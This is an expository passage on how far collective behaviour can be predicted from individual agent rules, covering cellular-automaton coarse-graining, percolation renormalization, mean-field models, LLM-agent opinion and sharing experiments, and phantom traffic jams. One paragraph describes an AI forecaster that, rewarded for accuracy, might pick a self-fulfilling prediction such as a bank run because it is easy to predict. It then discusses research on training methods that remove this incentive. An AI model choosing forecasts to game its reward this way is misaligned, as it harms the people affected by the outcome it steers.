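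In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson pointed out that this argument tacitly assumes that both the predictor and the chooser can finish their calculations. The predictor must work out the result of the chooser's reasoning, while the chooser must reproduce the predictor's, so the more calculation one of them does, the more the other needs. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction succeeds, whereas if only the chooser finishes, the predictor has to guess. They saw no reason to believe that both could finish.

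Scriven's argument therefore shows at most that every predictor could meet a chooser who escapes it, not that some chooser could escape every predictor. Giving the chooser unlimited time would not fix this, because if the predictor also had unlimited time, both might calculate forever without reaching an answer. The reply is convincing for secret predictions, and it turns the dispute into a question about computing resources. But it does not help a predictor who announces the prediction, since the chooser can then defy it without calculating anything.

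It is harder for a crowd than for one person to deliberately falsify a public prediction, even if everyone in the crowd is contrary. Suppose that when a forecast says a share p of commuters will take a road, a share 1 − p takes it. A forecast of 50% then comes true, and commuters would have to coordinate to falsify it. Palacio-Vera calls people who do the opposite of what they expect from others "hermits". In a model where people learn from their forecasting errors, a substantial share of hermits makes a correct public prediction possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe the public prediction.

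### When the readers or forecasters are software

Lewis and Richardson noted that Scriven's argument was meant to apply equally to "a suitable robot". Software agents could make R easier to find, because a forecaster with copies of them could test each possible announcement before publishing one. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that, with a good enough simulation of the response, a forecaster can train a nearly optimal model without experimenting on the real population. But this may require simulating the agents many times, and agents with a copy of the forecaster's program could use it to make the forecast wrong. Agents running the same software might also all change their behaviour at the same forecast value, which could create a jump in R that leaves no correct announcement.

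An AI forecaster rewarded for accuracy raises a different problem. When several forecasts would come true, the system might choose the one that makes the outcome easiest to predict, whatever its other effects. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) discusses training methods that avoid this incentive. At each step, the system adjusts its prediction while treating the outcome as fixed, much as in repeated retraining. The resulting forecasts are honest, and the system does not choose among them to serve a goal. But the forecast it reaches can depend on its starting prediction, so in the banking example it could still settle on predicting a bank run.

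## Coarse-graining and universality

Even a computationally irreducible system may have large-scale features that are easy to predict. One way to look for them is coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables, for example by treating a block of cells as a single cell. This helps most when the blocks follow their own rule, because a forecaster can then compute their later states from their earlier ones without simulating the individual cells.

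### An exact coarse description

Let f be the rule for the cells, and let P be a grouping that turns each block of N cells into one coarse cell. The grouping is exact if some rule g for the coarse cells satisfies

P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a))

for every starting row a, where f^N means running f for N steps. In words, running the original rule for N steps and then grouping gives the same result as grouping first and then running the new rule for one step.

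Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), illustrate the condition with Rule 128. Under this rule, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now, so a run of black cells loses one cell from each end at every step. Suppose we group the cells in pairs and call a pair black only if both of its cells are:

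```
                  cells                     pairs
step 0   . .|X X|X X|X X|X X|. .         . X X X X .
step 1   . .|. X|X X|X X|X .|. .
step 2   . .|. .|X X|X X|. .|. .         . . X X . .
```

Under Rule 128, a cell is black after two steps only if it and the two cells on each side of it were black at the start. For both cells of a pair, that condition covers the six cells in the pair and its two neighboring pairs. A pair is therefore black after two steps exactly when all three pairs were black at the start, so pairs also follow Rule 128.

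Other groupings fail, such as calling a pair black if at least one of its cells is black. An all-black row and a row in which every second cell is black then look the same, since every pair in both is black. After two steps the first row is still black and the second is white, so no rule for pairs could predict both.

Rule 90 also has an exact grouping. If a pair counts as black when exactly one of its cells is black, the pairs also follow Rule 90. After 20 rounds of pairing, one step of the coarse rule covers 2²⁰ (about a million) steps of the original.

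### Searching the 256 rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld first reported their search for exact groupings in 2004, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. A block of N two-coloured cells has 2^N possible patterns, and a grouping assigns black or white to each pattern. Blocks of four have 65,534 possible groupings, excluding the two that give every pattern the same colour. Israeli and Goldenfeld checked all of these and all the groupings for smaller blocks.

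A second search allowed more than two coarse colours. It started by treating two patterns as identical and merged further patterns wherever the condition required, until the condition held or all the patterns had merged into one.

The searches found exact groupings for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour-reversed versions. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they could find groupings for these too with more computing power. The table of outcomes for large blocks is enormous, but it follows entirely from the eight entries of the original rule, so it has many regularities that a grouping could use. Their experiments with random rules support this argument, which they did not prove.

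Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, wrote a faster search that abandons a partial grouping as soon as it breaks the condition. They used a laptop to search exhaustively for groupings that turn one of the 256 rules into another, with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new pairs of rules, all with blocks of five or six cells. They left open whether the 16 exceptions have any exact grouping.

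### Trivial and useful groupings

An exact coarse description can give almost no information about a system. The Turing-complete Rule 110 never produces the pattern white, black, white, black, white, so that pattern can appear only in the starting row. If we colour each five-cell block black when it has that pattern and white otherwise, every block is white from the first coarse step onwards. This description is exact, but it predicts only that one pattern will not occur. By Song and Grochow's list, 32 of their 56 discoveries are of this kind.

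Rule 110 has other exact groupings, but they keep too much detail. One merges only two of the 64 six-cell patterns, and the resulting 63-colour automaton is as complex as the original.

Some groupings are more informative. Rule 146 produces a random-looking pattern, but if a block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow Rule 128, under which solid black regions shrink at a steady rate. Changing cells inside a white block can permanently alter the pattern of individual cells, but it doesn't change the colour of any block as long as the altered block stays white. In Rule 184, a simple model of cars on a one-lane road, each pair of cells can be empty, half full or full, and these three densities follow their own rule.

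The best example of coarse-graining a Turing-complete system is a 14-colour automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Albert and Culik left part of its rule unspecified. When Israeli and Goldenfeld had cells keep their colour in the unspecified cases, they found a four-colour coarse version in which nothing ever changes. This version correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything else.

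Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity. Albert and Culik's automaton supports this, but the figure of 240 rules out of 256 makes the case look stronger than it is, because it counts rules whose coarse descriptions are nearly empty. A predictable coarse variable also may not be one that anybody wants to predict. For instance, the blocks of Rule 146 show which solid regions survive, but not what share of all cells is black.

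### Renormalization

Many models of populations involve chance, and for these an approximate grouping may be the best available. Renormalization repeats such a grouping many times and tracks how the system's parameters change. Percolation, a standard model of connection, is a short example.

Suppose each person on a large triangular lattice has six neighbours and, independently of the others, has probability p of being willing to pass on a message. Willing neighbours form clusters, and a message can cross the lattice only if one cluster spans it. On an infinite lattice, this becomes possible at a sharp threshold value of p.

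To find it, group the points into triangles of three and call a triangle willing if at least two of its members are. All three are willing with probability p³, and exactly two are with probability 3p²(1 − p). The triangles form a new triangular lattice, in which the probability of being willing is

p' = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Grouping leaves a probability of 0, 1/2 or 1 unchanged. Starting from 0.6, repeated grouping gives 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, so the lattice looks more and more like one where everyone is willing. Starting from 0.4, the probability falls towards 0 in the same way. The tipping point is therefore 1/2, which is the exact value for this lattice.

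The same formula shows how clusters grow near the tipping point. Below it, the typical width of the large clusters is roughly proportional to |p − 1/2|^(−ν), where ν is called a critical exponent. Near 1/2, the slope of the formula for p' is 3/2, so each grouping multiplies the distance from the tipping point by 1.5. A triangle covers three times the area of a point, so the spacing of the new lattice is √3 times larger and a cluster's width, counted in lattice spacings, is √3 times smaller. The two changes agree only if 1.5^ν = √3, which gives

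ν = ln √3 / ln 1.5 ≈ 1.35.

The exact exponent is 4/3, and *Quantum site percolation on triangular lattice and the integer quantum Hall effect* (2008) gives the error as 1.6%. With this exponent, halving the distance from the tipping point makes clusters about 2.5 times as wide.

The calculation is only approximate because grouping can break one cluster into pieces or join separate ones, as *Percolation and Deconfinement in SU(2) Gauge Theory* points out. It also gets the tipping point right partly by luck. A majority vote treats willing and unwilling people alike, so it leaves 1/2 unchanged and puts the tipping point there on any lattice, but the true value for a square lattice is about 0.593. *Percolation, Renormalization and the Quantum-Hall Transition* uses a different grouping for a square lattice whose links, rather than points, are present at random, and gets an exponent of 1.43, about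 7% too high.

### Shared exponents, different tipping points

Universality, in physics, means that systems with different details share the same large-scale behaviour. Stauffer (2007), in *Scaling Properties, Fractals, and the Renormalisation Group Approach to Percolation*, reports these values:

| Lattice | Neighbours | Tipping point | Exponent ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 3 | 0.697 | 4/3 |
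| Square | 4 | 0.593 | 4/3 |
| Triangular | 6 | 0.500 | 4/3 |
| Cubic | 6 | 0.312 | 0.88 |

The exponent depends on the number of dimensions, so the three flat lattices have the same exponent even though their tipping points differ. The triangular and cubic lattices have different exponents, despite having the same number of neighbours. Much of the evidence that exponents agree across lattices comes from computer simulations. Full proofs came first for special cases such as the triangular lattice, as *The near-critical random bond FK-percolation model* (2025) describes.

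For a forecaster, the tipping point often matters more than the exponent. If 55% of people are willing to pass on a message, the message can cross a triangular lattice but not a square one. The exponent is the same for both lattices, so knowing it would not help to tell them apart.

Exponents describe how the outcome changes near the tipping point. On any of the flat lattices, the share of people in the spanning cluster grows as the distance above the tipping point raised to the power 5/36. Because this power is so small, a population 100 times closer to the tipping point still has a spanning cluster about half as large. The message's reach therefore rises very steeply just past the tipping point. But the constant that converts this power into an actual share differs between lattices.

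Universality also has conditions:

- The interaction must be local. If people are linked at random regardless of distance, ν falls to 1/2.
- The system must be close to its tipping point. Farther away, the details of the lattice affect cluster sizes too.
- The population must be large. In a small one, the sharp tipping point becomes a gradual change.

Even under these conditions, some quantities are less universal than others. Stauffer notes that exponents that describe how a system changes over time can depend on the updating rule, which matters for forecasting when something will happen. Some researchers also question whether percolation exponents apply to how real polymer gels set, the kind of problem Paul Flory developed the theory for in 1941.

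### Batterman and his critics

The philosopher Robert Batterman argued in *The Devil in the Details* (2002) that universality needs its own kind of explanation. Someone could derive the exponent in full detail for the square and triangular lattices separately and still not know why the two agree. Renormalization explains the agreement by showing that the differences between the lattices stop mattering at large scales. Batterman also held that the infinite system is essential to this explanation, which he saw as a problem for the view that theories of the parts explain the whole.

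Jeremy Butterfield replied in 2011 that a large finite system already behaves almost like an infinite one, so the infinite system is a convenient approximation and does not threaten reduction. Batterman and Collin Rice later denied that the features shared by different systems are enough to explain their common behaviour. Marc Lange objected in 2015 that their account risks relying on shared features after all.

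Butterfield's reply seems right for forecasting, since every real population is finite and a forecaster needs only an approximation. It doesn't refute Batterman's point about explanation. Either way, the percolation calculation starts from the rule for individual points and reaches a large-scale result without simulating any of them.

### Models that depend on few parameters

Details can also become unimportant far from any tipping point. Suppose one walker moves a step left or right with equal probability. A second walker stays put three times out of four, and otherwise moves two steps left or right with equal probability. A single move is enough to tell them apart. After 10,000 moves, both have an average position of zero and a standard deviation of 100 steps, and their positions follow almost the same bell curve, because by then only the average and variance of a single move matter.

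In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Benjamin Machta and colleagues measured how strongly a model's observable behaviour responds to changes in each combination of its parameters. In a model of hopping particles, many combinations mattered at first, but only a few still had much effect after a long time. The same happened when they observed only the coarse-scale behaviour of the Ising model, a model of magnets in which each atom points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. They proposed that this reduction in the number of important combinations helps to explain why simple theories work in many fields.

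If a population behaves this way, a forecaster can ignore most of the agent rule but has to measure the few important combinations accurately. Which ones are important depends on the question. The probability of staying put affects the walker's distant future almost entirely through the variance, but it is crucial for predicting the next move.

### An Ising-type model of LLM agents

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simple model of this kind could predict the behaviour of LLM agents. They ran about 10,000 communities, most of them with 32 agents. Each agent had its own persona or area of mathematical expertise and gave one of two possible answers to a maths problem or a political statement. Over eight rounds, the agents exchanged short messages with their neighbours in a fixed network and answered again. The prompt described each neighbour as someone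 the agent tended to agree with (friendly) or disagree with (unfriendly).

Calling the two answers yes and no, the fitted model can be written as

P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), with h = aF + bU + g.

Here F is the number of friendly neighbours who currently answer yes minus the number who answer no, and U is the same difference for unfriendly neighbours. The weights a and b measure the neighbours' influence, and g is the agent's own leaning, which the model estimates from the persona and the question. El and colleagues fitted a version with 19 weights, 16 of which determine g.

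They fitted the weights on half of the questions and tested the model on the other half. Since agents seldom change their answers, a forecast that nobody ever will can look accurate. The researchers therefore gave equal weight to changes and non-changes, and to each answer, so that always predicting no change from one round to the next scores 50%. Across four language models, both types of question, and both familiar and new random networks, the scores were:

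| Forecasting method | Next round | All eight rounds, from the first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 75–86% | 61–77% |
| Agents respond only to the average opinion | 54–74% | 55–68% |
| Agents ignore one another | 45–61% | 45–61% |
| Answers never change | 50% | 53–65% |

The fitted model came first in every comparison in this test, but its lead was sometimes tiny. On maths questions over all eight rounds, it beat the average-opinion method by 10 to 13 points for GPT-4o-mini, but by less than four points for the other three language models. A further test used 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on a single network for both fitting and testing. There, the average-opinion method did better on maths questions (70.9% against 67.4%), but the fitted model was well ahead on political statements (70.4% against 56.3%).

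The model was better at predicting how often different outcomes occur. El and colleagues sorted communities by whether they stayed split, reached a majority, lost a majority, switched sides or kept their original majority. The predicted shares were off by an average of about three percentage points for maths and five for politics. The outcome for a single community is harder to predict, because repeated runs with the same agents, question and network often ended differently.

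In six of the eight combinations of language model and question type, the fitted weight b was positive, so agents moved slightly towards neighbours they supposedly tended to disagree with. A forecaster who relied on the prompt's wording would have expected the opposite. The weights therefore have to come from observed behaviour, so this method still requires running some communities before it can predict others.

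The experiment was also simple in other ways. Agents knew about earlier rounds only through the latest messages, the networks never changed, and the model represents each message only by the answer it supports. The researchers also chose questions on which the agents' answers varied, because otherwise there would have been little to predict.

### Why a good fit is not universality

El and colleagues conclude that the collective behaviour of AI agents follows "compact and predictive dynamical laws". Their results support this for the communities they studied but do not establish universality in the physicist's sense. An S-shaped curve with a few weights can describe many kinds of yes-or-no choice, even when the systems behind them share no exponents. The walkers also need only two parameters, although neither is near a tipping point.

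The researchers added noise to the fitted model, not to the language models, and found a "critical temperature", the amount of randomness at which a community's average opinion fluctuates most. They describe it as a small-system analogue of a real phase transition, and they did not measure critical exponents.

To test universality, researchers would run communities of, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, find the tipping point for each language model, and check whether the exponents near it are the same across models. Even if the exponents matched, the tipping points could differ. In the existing experiments, the weight on friendly neighbours varied from 0.99 to 3.03, so a forecaster would have to measure that weight again for each new language model.

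## Mean-field and continuum approximations

The most drastic form of coarse-graining describes a whole population by one number, such as the share of agents that have adopted a behaviour. A mean-field approximation produces an equation for that number by assuming each agent responds to the average of the others rather than to particular neighbours. As with the rumour equation, solving this equation takes no more work for a larger population.

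### From agent rules to an equation

Suppose agents can catch a habit from one another, such as ending messages with a certain phrase. Each agent with the habit contacts random members of the population at an average rate of β per day, and any member without the habit adopts it on contact. Each agent with the habit also drops it at an average rate of γ per day and may catch it again later.

If a share x of the N agents have the habit, they make βNx contacts per day. A fraction 1 − x of these contacts reach agents without it, so βNx(1 − x) agents adopt the habit per day while γNx drop it. Dividing the difference by N gives

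dx/dt = βx(1 − x) − γx.

The share stops changing at x = 0 and at x = 1 − γ/β, which is one third when β/γ = 1.5. With γ = 1 and β = 1.5, the share moves towards one third. When 10% of agents have the habit, 13.5% of the population adopts it per day and 10% drops it, so the share rises. When 50% have it, 37.5% adopt it and 50% drop it, so the share falls. A population that starts at 1% reaches 27% after ten days and 33% after twenty. If β is smaller than γ, the habit disappears, so there is a tipping point at β = γ.

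The derivation treats x as a definite number, although chance makes it vary from run to run. The average number of adoptions depends on the average of x(1 − x), which equals x(1 − x) evaluated at the average x, minus the variance of x. The equation omits this variance, so it is accurate only if x varies little between runs.

### Kurtz's theorem

In 1970 and 1971, the mathematician Thomas Kurtz proved that this variation becomes negligible in large populations. The theorem covers models in which agents of the same type are interchangeable and the rates of change depend smoothly on the shares of each type. For any length of time T and any margin of error, the probability that the share differs from the equation's prediction by more than that margin at any moment before T approaches zero as N grows, provided the starting share approaches the one used in the equation. The typical deviation shrinks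 in proportion to 1/√N.

The standard deviation of the habit's share around its settled value is about √(γ/(βN)). With β/γ = 1.5, this is 8 percentage points for 100 agents and 0.8 points for 10,000. The theorem doesn't predict which agents have the habit, and those agents keep changing even while the share stays near one third.

### Five ways to go wrong

Mean-field approximations fail most often because of local correlation. Suppose the agents stand in a long line and each contacts only its two neighbours, choosing between them at random. Agents with the habit then tend to stand together, so many of their contacts are with agents who already have it. In an unbroken run of ten, only the two end agents can reach anyone new, and only with half of their contacts. The run therefore causes β adoptions per day, whereas ten agents scattered through a large population would cause almost 10β. In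 simulations, the tipping point for the line is near β/γ = 3.3, so the habit dies out at β/γ = 1.5.

Local contact can also change how long a process takes. *Dynamics of Majority Rule in Two-State Interacting Spins Systems* studies agents that repeatedly form small groups and adopt the majority opinion of their group. The time to reach consensus grows as the logarithm of the number of agents, N, if the groups are random, but as a power of N if each group is a cluster of neighbours on a lattice.

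Unequal numbers of contacts cause errors even without clustering. Suppose 90% of agents have two contacts and 10% have 22, for an average of four. The well-connected agents account for 55% of link ends, so an agent reached through a random link has 13 contacts on average. If the habit passes along each link at a rate of 0.15γ, an agent with four contacts passes it on 0.6 times before dropping it, and an equation based on the average predicts that the habit will die out. But agents reached through links pass it on almost twice on average, so the habit spreads.

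When only a few agents have the habit, chance decides whether it survives. Let p be the probability that a habit started by one agent in a large population dies out early. With β/γ = 1.5, there is a 40% chance that the agent drops the habit before passing it on. Otherwise two agents have the habit, and both lines have to die out. This gives p = 0.4 + 0.6p², whose solution below 1 is two thirds. The mean-field equation predicts growth to one third of the population from any positive start, but a habit started by one agent dies out early two times out of three. With ten initial agents, the risk of early extinction falls to about 2%.

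Near a tipping point, even a large population can deviate substantially from the equation's forecast. With 10,000 agents and β/γ = 1.02, the equation gives a settled share of 2%, but random variation moves the share by about one percentage point. Measurement errors also matter more. Underestimating β by 2% lowers the forecast from 33% to 32% when β/γ is 1.5, but when β/γ is 1.02, it leads to the false forecast that the habit will vanish.

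The equation predicts that the habit persists for ever at a share of one third, but in any finite population the habit eventually dies out. By chance, all agents will at some point be without it, and then nobody can catch it again. If agents keep the habit for a day on average, the expected time until this happens is about 2,000 days for 100 agents and about two million days for 200. This does not contradict Kurtz's theorem, which fixes the period before letting the population grow. A forecaster can use the equation to predict next month's share, and usually next year's, but not whether the habit will last for ever.

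### Majority-following and group size

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) describes an experiment in which small groups and long waits both matter. The experiment tested whether groups of LLM agents could agree on one of two meaningless options. Each group started evenly split. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the others with their current opinions and chose its own, with no memory of earlier steps.

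Let m be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. For nine of the ten language models they examined, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(cm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call the number c the majority force. At c = 0, agents choose at random, and a large c means that they almost always follow the majority. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

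If each agent chooses once per unit of time on average, the mean-field equation is dm/dt = tanh(cm) − m. When c is 1 or less, m settles only at 0, an even split. When c is greater than 1, the even split is unstable and one option gains a lasting majority. At c = 1.5, for example, m settles at 0.86 or −0.86, so 93% of agents choose the same option.

A finite group can reach complete agreement, although the equation never does. In a nearly unanimous group, each agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2c), so there are about Ne^(−2c) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when c exceeds ½ ln N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by analysing fluctuations around the settled value. The expected time to reach unanimity grows as the logarithm of N above the threshold and exponentially with N below it, where unanimity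 requires a rare coincidence.

For most of the models, the majority force weakened in large groups, while the force needed for unanimity rose. The two met at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. Testing a group of ten could therefore lead to wrong predictions about a group of 500 that uses the same model.

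The reason the majority force weakens is less clear. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to how models estimate the count from a long list of opinions. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major differences in simple counting tasks and attributed the effect to the social setting. Misreading lists cannot fully explain why unanimity has a size limit, because even a constant majority force would eventually fall below ½ ln N as N grows. It could still explain why a large group fails to form any lasting majority, since that failure requires c to fall below 1.

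### Sharing posts on a network

In De Marzo's groups, every agent saw all the others. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studied agents that see only their own contacts. Each population had 1,000 agents, all using the small open-weight model mistral:7b. The prompt described the agent as a social media user trying to maximise engagement, showed it a post, and stated how many of the accounts it followed supported the post. The agent then chose whether to share it.

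The four posts called for limiting migration, stopping migration, defunding the police and a right to own guns. Baumann and Starnini used three kinds of network. Two were random, with averages of two and five contacts per agent. In the third, the average was about six, but most agents had three to five contacts and a few hubs had far more, up to 155. A randomly chosen group of agents shared the post at the start. Each time another of their contacts shared it, the other agents decided whether to share it too, and nobody could undo a decision to share. For each post and network, the researchers ran 100 cascades at each of up to 12 sizes of the starting group.

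They also measured how a single agent responds when m of its k contacts are sharing. For each combination of m and k, they asked the model the question 200 times and recorded the proportion of yes answers, f(m, k). They used 147 values of k, which covered every number of contacts in their networks.

Agents did not decide whether to share based on a fixed number or a fixed fraction of contacts who had shared. When two of ten contacts had shared, the probability of sharing was at most 1%. When 20 of 100 had shared, it was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. The prompt stated the count, so agents misreading a list cannot explain this difference. The probability depended most on the post when agents had few contacts. With one sharer among three contacts, it was 82% for the gun post and at most 23% for the others.

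To predict a cascade, Baumann and Starnini first calculated the probability that an agent has shared by the time m of its contacts have done so:

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

If an agent has a 20% chance of sharing at the first request and 50% at the second, for instance, it has a 60% chance of having shared after both. They then used a mean-field theory that James Gleeson and Diarmuid Cahalane published in 2007. Let q be the probability that the agent at the end of a random link eventually shares, and let s be the share of agents that start the cascade. Then

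q = s + (1 − s)A(q),

where A(q) is the average of F over agents reached through a link, if each of their other contacts shares with probability q. Starting from q = 0 and substituting repeatedly gives the solution, from which a similar average gives the final share of the population. The theory keeps track of how many contacts agents have but not of who is connected to whom. It assumes that the network has few short loops and that the numbers of contacts of linked agents are unrelated.

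The predictions, including those of the tipping points, closely matched the full simulations on all three networks. The main exception was the police post, which spread slightly earlier than predicted. The post on limiting migration also spread early, but by less.

Baumann and Starnini then tested the effect of ignoring the number of contacts in the forecast. They averaged the measured responses at each fraction of sharing contacts and gave every agent the result. The first figure in the table is the tipping point, the starting share at which the theory with the full response predicts that half the population will share. The second is the mean error this averaging causes in the final share, in percentage points, across starting shares from 0.5% to 30%.

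| Post | Random, 2 contacts | Random, 5 contacts | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 21.4%; 12.6 | 10.2%; 10.8 | 6.1%; 19.0 |
| Stop migration | none up to 30%; 7.5 | 21.1%; 7.2 | 13.3%; 36.3 |
| Defund the police | 18.7%; 1.3 | 13.5%; 6.8 | 9.9%; 29.6 |
| Right to own guns | 1.6%; 18.2 | 5.8%; 3.6 | 4.4%; 14.8 |

The errors on the network with hubs arise partly because the approximation averages agents' responses with equal weight on every number of contacts that occurs. Agents with ten or more contacts make up 11% of that population but get 94% of the weight. A smaller fraction of sharers is enough to persuade them, so the average makes typical agents seem far too willing to share. Weighting each number of contacts by how many agents have it reduces the mean error across the 12 cases from 14.0 to 9.0 points. Weighting it by how often links lead to such agents reduces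 the mean error to 7.6 points. Both weightings increase the error in three cases.

The direction of the error also varies. Averaging usually made cascades look too easy to start, but on the sparsest network it underestimated the gun post's final share by up to about 50 percentage points. The average response to one sharer among three contacts was 45%, while the measured response was 82%. No correction based on the network alone could fix both kinds of error. Averaging caused no error on networks where every agent had the same number of contacts.

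A response measured in one large group gave even worse predictions in most cases. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response measured with 155 contacts. Every network tipped at the smallest starting share when they matched the fraction of sharers, but the post hardly spread when they matched the number of sharers.

The success of the full response is not very surprising, because each decision was a separate query with no memory and depended only on the post, m and k. As Baumann and Starnini acknowledge, replacing the model with a random draw from f(m, k) should therefore produce the same cascades, apart from measurement error. The more informative results are that the mean-field theory works on these networks and that leaving out the number of contacts causes large errors. The experiment covers one small model, one prompt and four posts, on artificial networks. If agents had memory,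 each agent's successive decisions would no longer be independent, and the formula for F would fail. Agents that write replies or choose among many actions would require many more measurements.

The method also takes a lot of computation to set up. Measuring the response took about two million queries per post. On the network with hubs, a full cascade needs at most about 6,000 decisions, because each link can prompt each of its two agents only once. Two million queries would therefore be enough for more than 300 full simulations. The measurements become worthwhile when a forecaster wants to compare many networks or starting shares, since each further prediction needs no queries.

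### From colliding particles to fluids

The habit equation uses one average for the whole population. A continuum equation uses a separate average, such as a fluid's density or velocity, at every point in space and does not track individual molecules. In 1900, the mathematician David Hilbert called for a rigorous derivation of such equations from the laws that govern particles.

In *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025), Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma derived the equations of fluid motion from Newton's laws, starting with small hard spheres that bounce off one another. They first derived Boltzmann's equation, which describes how many particles have each position and velocity, and then derived the fluid equations from it by letting the collision rate grow without limit. This was difficult because the second step needs Boltzmann's equation to hold through a great many collisions, and Oscar Lanford's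 1975 proof of the first step covered only a period so short that most particles never collide. As *On particles and waves* (2026) explains, the result applies to a rarefied gas of hard spheres, so it does not cover a liquid such as water.

Even a well-founded continuum equation may stop describing the system it models. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of viscous fluids, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof, found by an AI system, that such a flow can. The fluid starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force, and a vortex in it shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit while the fluid's energy stays finite. A real fluid cannot do this, so the equations no longer describe it, and a forecaster would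 have to track individual particles instead.

*A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) showed that the force can be arbitrarily weak if the fluid is already moving. It also reports that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster have announced a breakdown with no force at all. These flows are carefully constructed, and the proofs are not evidence that ordinary flows behave this way.

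The habit equation cannot break down like this because x always stays between 0 and 1, but equations for agents that move around can. For example, the Keller–Segel equations describe cells that release a chemical and move towards higher concentrations of it. On a flat surface, if there are enough cells, the equations can predict an infinite density within a finite time. The basic equations leave out the space that cells take up, which limits how densely real cells can gather.

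## Phantom traffic jams predicted from driver rules

Motorway traffic sometimes slows to a crawl and speeds up again even with no accident and every lane open. These phantom jams are a good test of prediction from agent rules because a short rule describes each driver, a calculation on paper gives the densities at which jams should form by themselves, and researchers have run the experiment with real cars. The calculation starts from individual drivers, unlike continuum descriptions, which treat traffic as a fluid.

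### The optimal velocity model

In the optimal velocity model, a driver has a preferred speed for every gap to the car ahead and accelerates or brakes towards it. Bando, Hasebe and colleagues (1994), in *Structure Stability of Congestion in Traffic Dynamics*, write the rule as

acceleration = a[V(h) − v].

Here v is the car's speed and h is the gap, measured between the same point on each car. The function V gives the preferred speed, which rises with the gap and levels off when the road ahead is clear. The sensitivity a measures how quickly the driver adjusts toward the preferred speed.

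The model leaves out overtaking and differences between drivers. It also puts no limit on acceleration, a flaw that *A Saturation-Based Optimal Velocity Model for Traffic Flow Dynamics* (2025) describes as particularly relevant in dense traffic.

If every car has the same gap b and drives at speed V(b), nobody needs to accelerate and the even flow can last forever. But if one driver brakes briefly, the next reacts a little late, gets too close and may have to slow down more than the first did. A jam forms if such disturbances grow rather than shrink as they pass from car to car.

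### When even flow becomes unstable

Suppose a car is a small distance y ahead of its place in the even flow, and the car in front of it is a distance Y ahead of its own place. The gap is then b + Y − y. For small displacements, the preferred speed changes by f(Y − y), where f is the slope of V at the gap b. The driver's rule becomes

y″ = a[f(Y − y) − y′],

where y′ is the car's extra speed and y″ is its acceleration.

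Now let the car in front swing regularly back and forth around its place with frequency ω. The follower settles into a swing with the same frequency but a different size. Solving the equation gives the ratio of the two sizes, which Bando, Hasebe and colleagues, in *Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model with Explicit Delay*, derive in a more general form:

(follower's swing / leader's swing)² = a²f² / [a²f² + a(a − 2f)ω² + ω⁴].

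The follower swings more than the leader if the last two terms of the denominator add up to less than zero, which means that

ω² < a(2f − a).

Some frequency meets this condition only if 2f is greater than a. Even flow is therefore unstable when

f > a/2,

or when the slope of the speed-gap curve exceeds half the driver's sensitivity. Jams form if drivers change their preferred speed sharply with the gap but are slow to reach it. On a circular road, the threshold is slightly higher if there are few cars. With 22 cars, the difference is about 2%.

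Bando and colleagues use the curve V(h) = tanh(h − 2) + tanh 2 with a sensitivity of 1, in arbitrary units. The slope of this curve is 1 − tanh²(h − 2). It exceeds 1/2 when tanh(h − 2) lies between −0.707 and 0.707, so evenly spaced traffic is unstable for gaps between about 1.12 and 2.88. On a circuit 200 units long, this corresponds to 70 to 178 cars. Drivers' preferred speed hardly changes with the gap when there are fewer cars and they are near top speed, or when there are more and they are crawling.

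This forecast needs no simulation and covers circuits of every length. Bando and colleagues checked it by simulating 100 cars on a circuit of 200 units. The average gap was 2 units. At that gap, the slope is 1 and a disturbance at the most unstable frequency grows by about 15% from each car to the next. When they moved one car forward by 0.1 units, the even flow broke up into jams.

### Cars on a circular track

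Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues (2008) had 22 cars follow one another around a flat circle 230 metres in circumference. They spaced the cars evenly and chose a density at which they expected even flow to be unstable. The circle had no bottleneck, but a jam formed and travelled backwards around it at about the speed of jams on real motorways. The jam appeared after roughly ten minutes, according to *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009).

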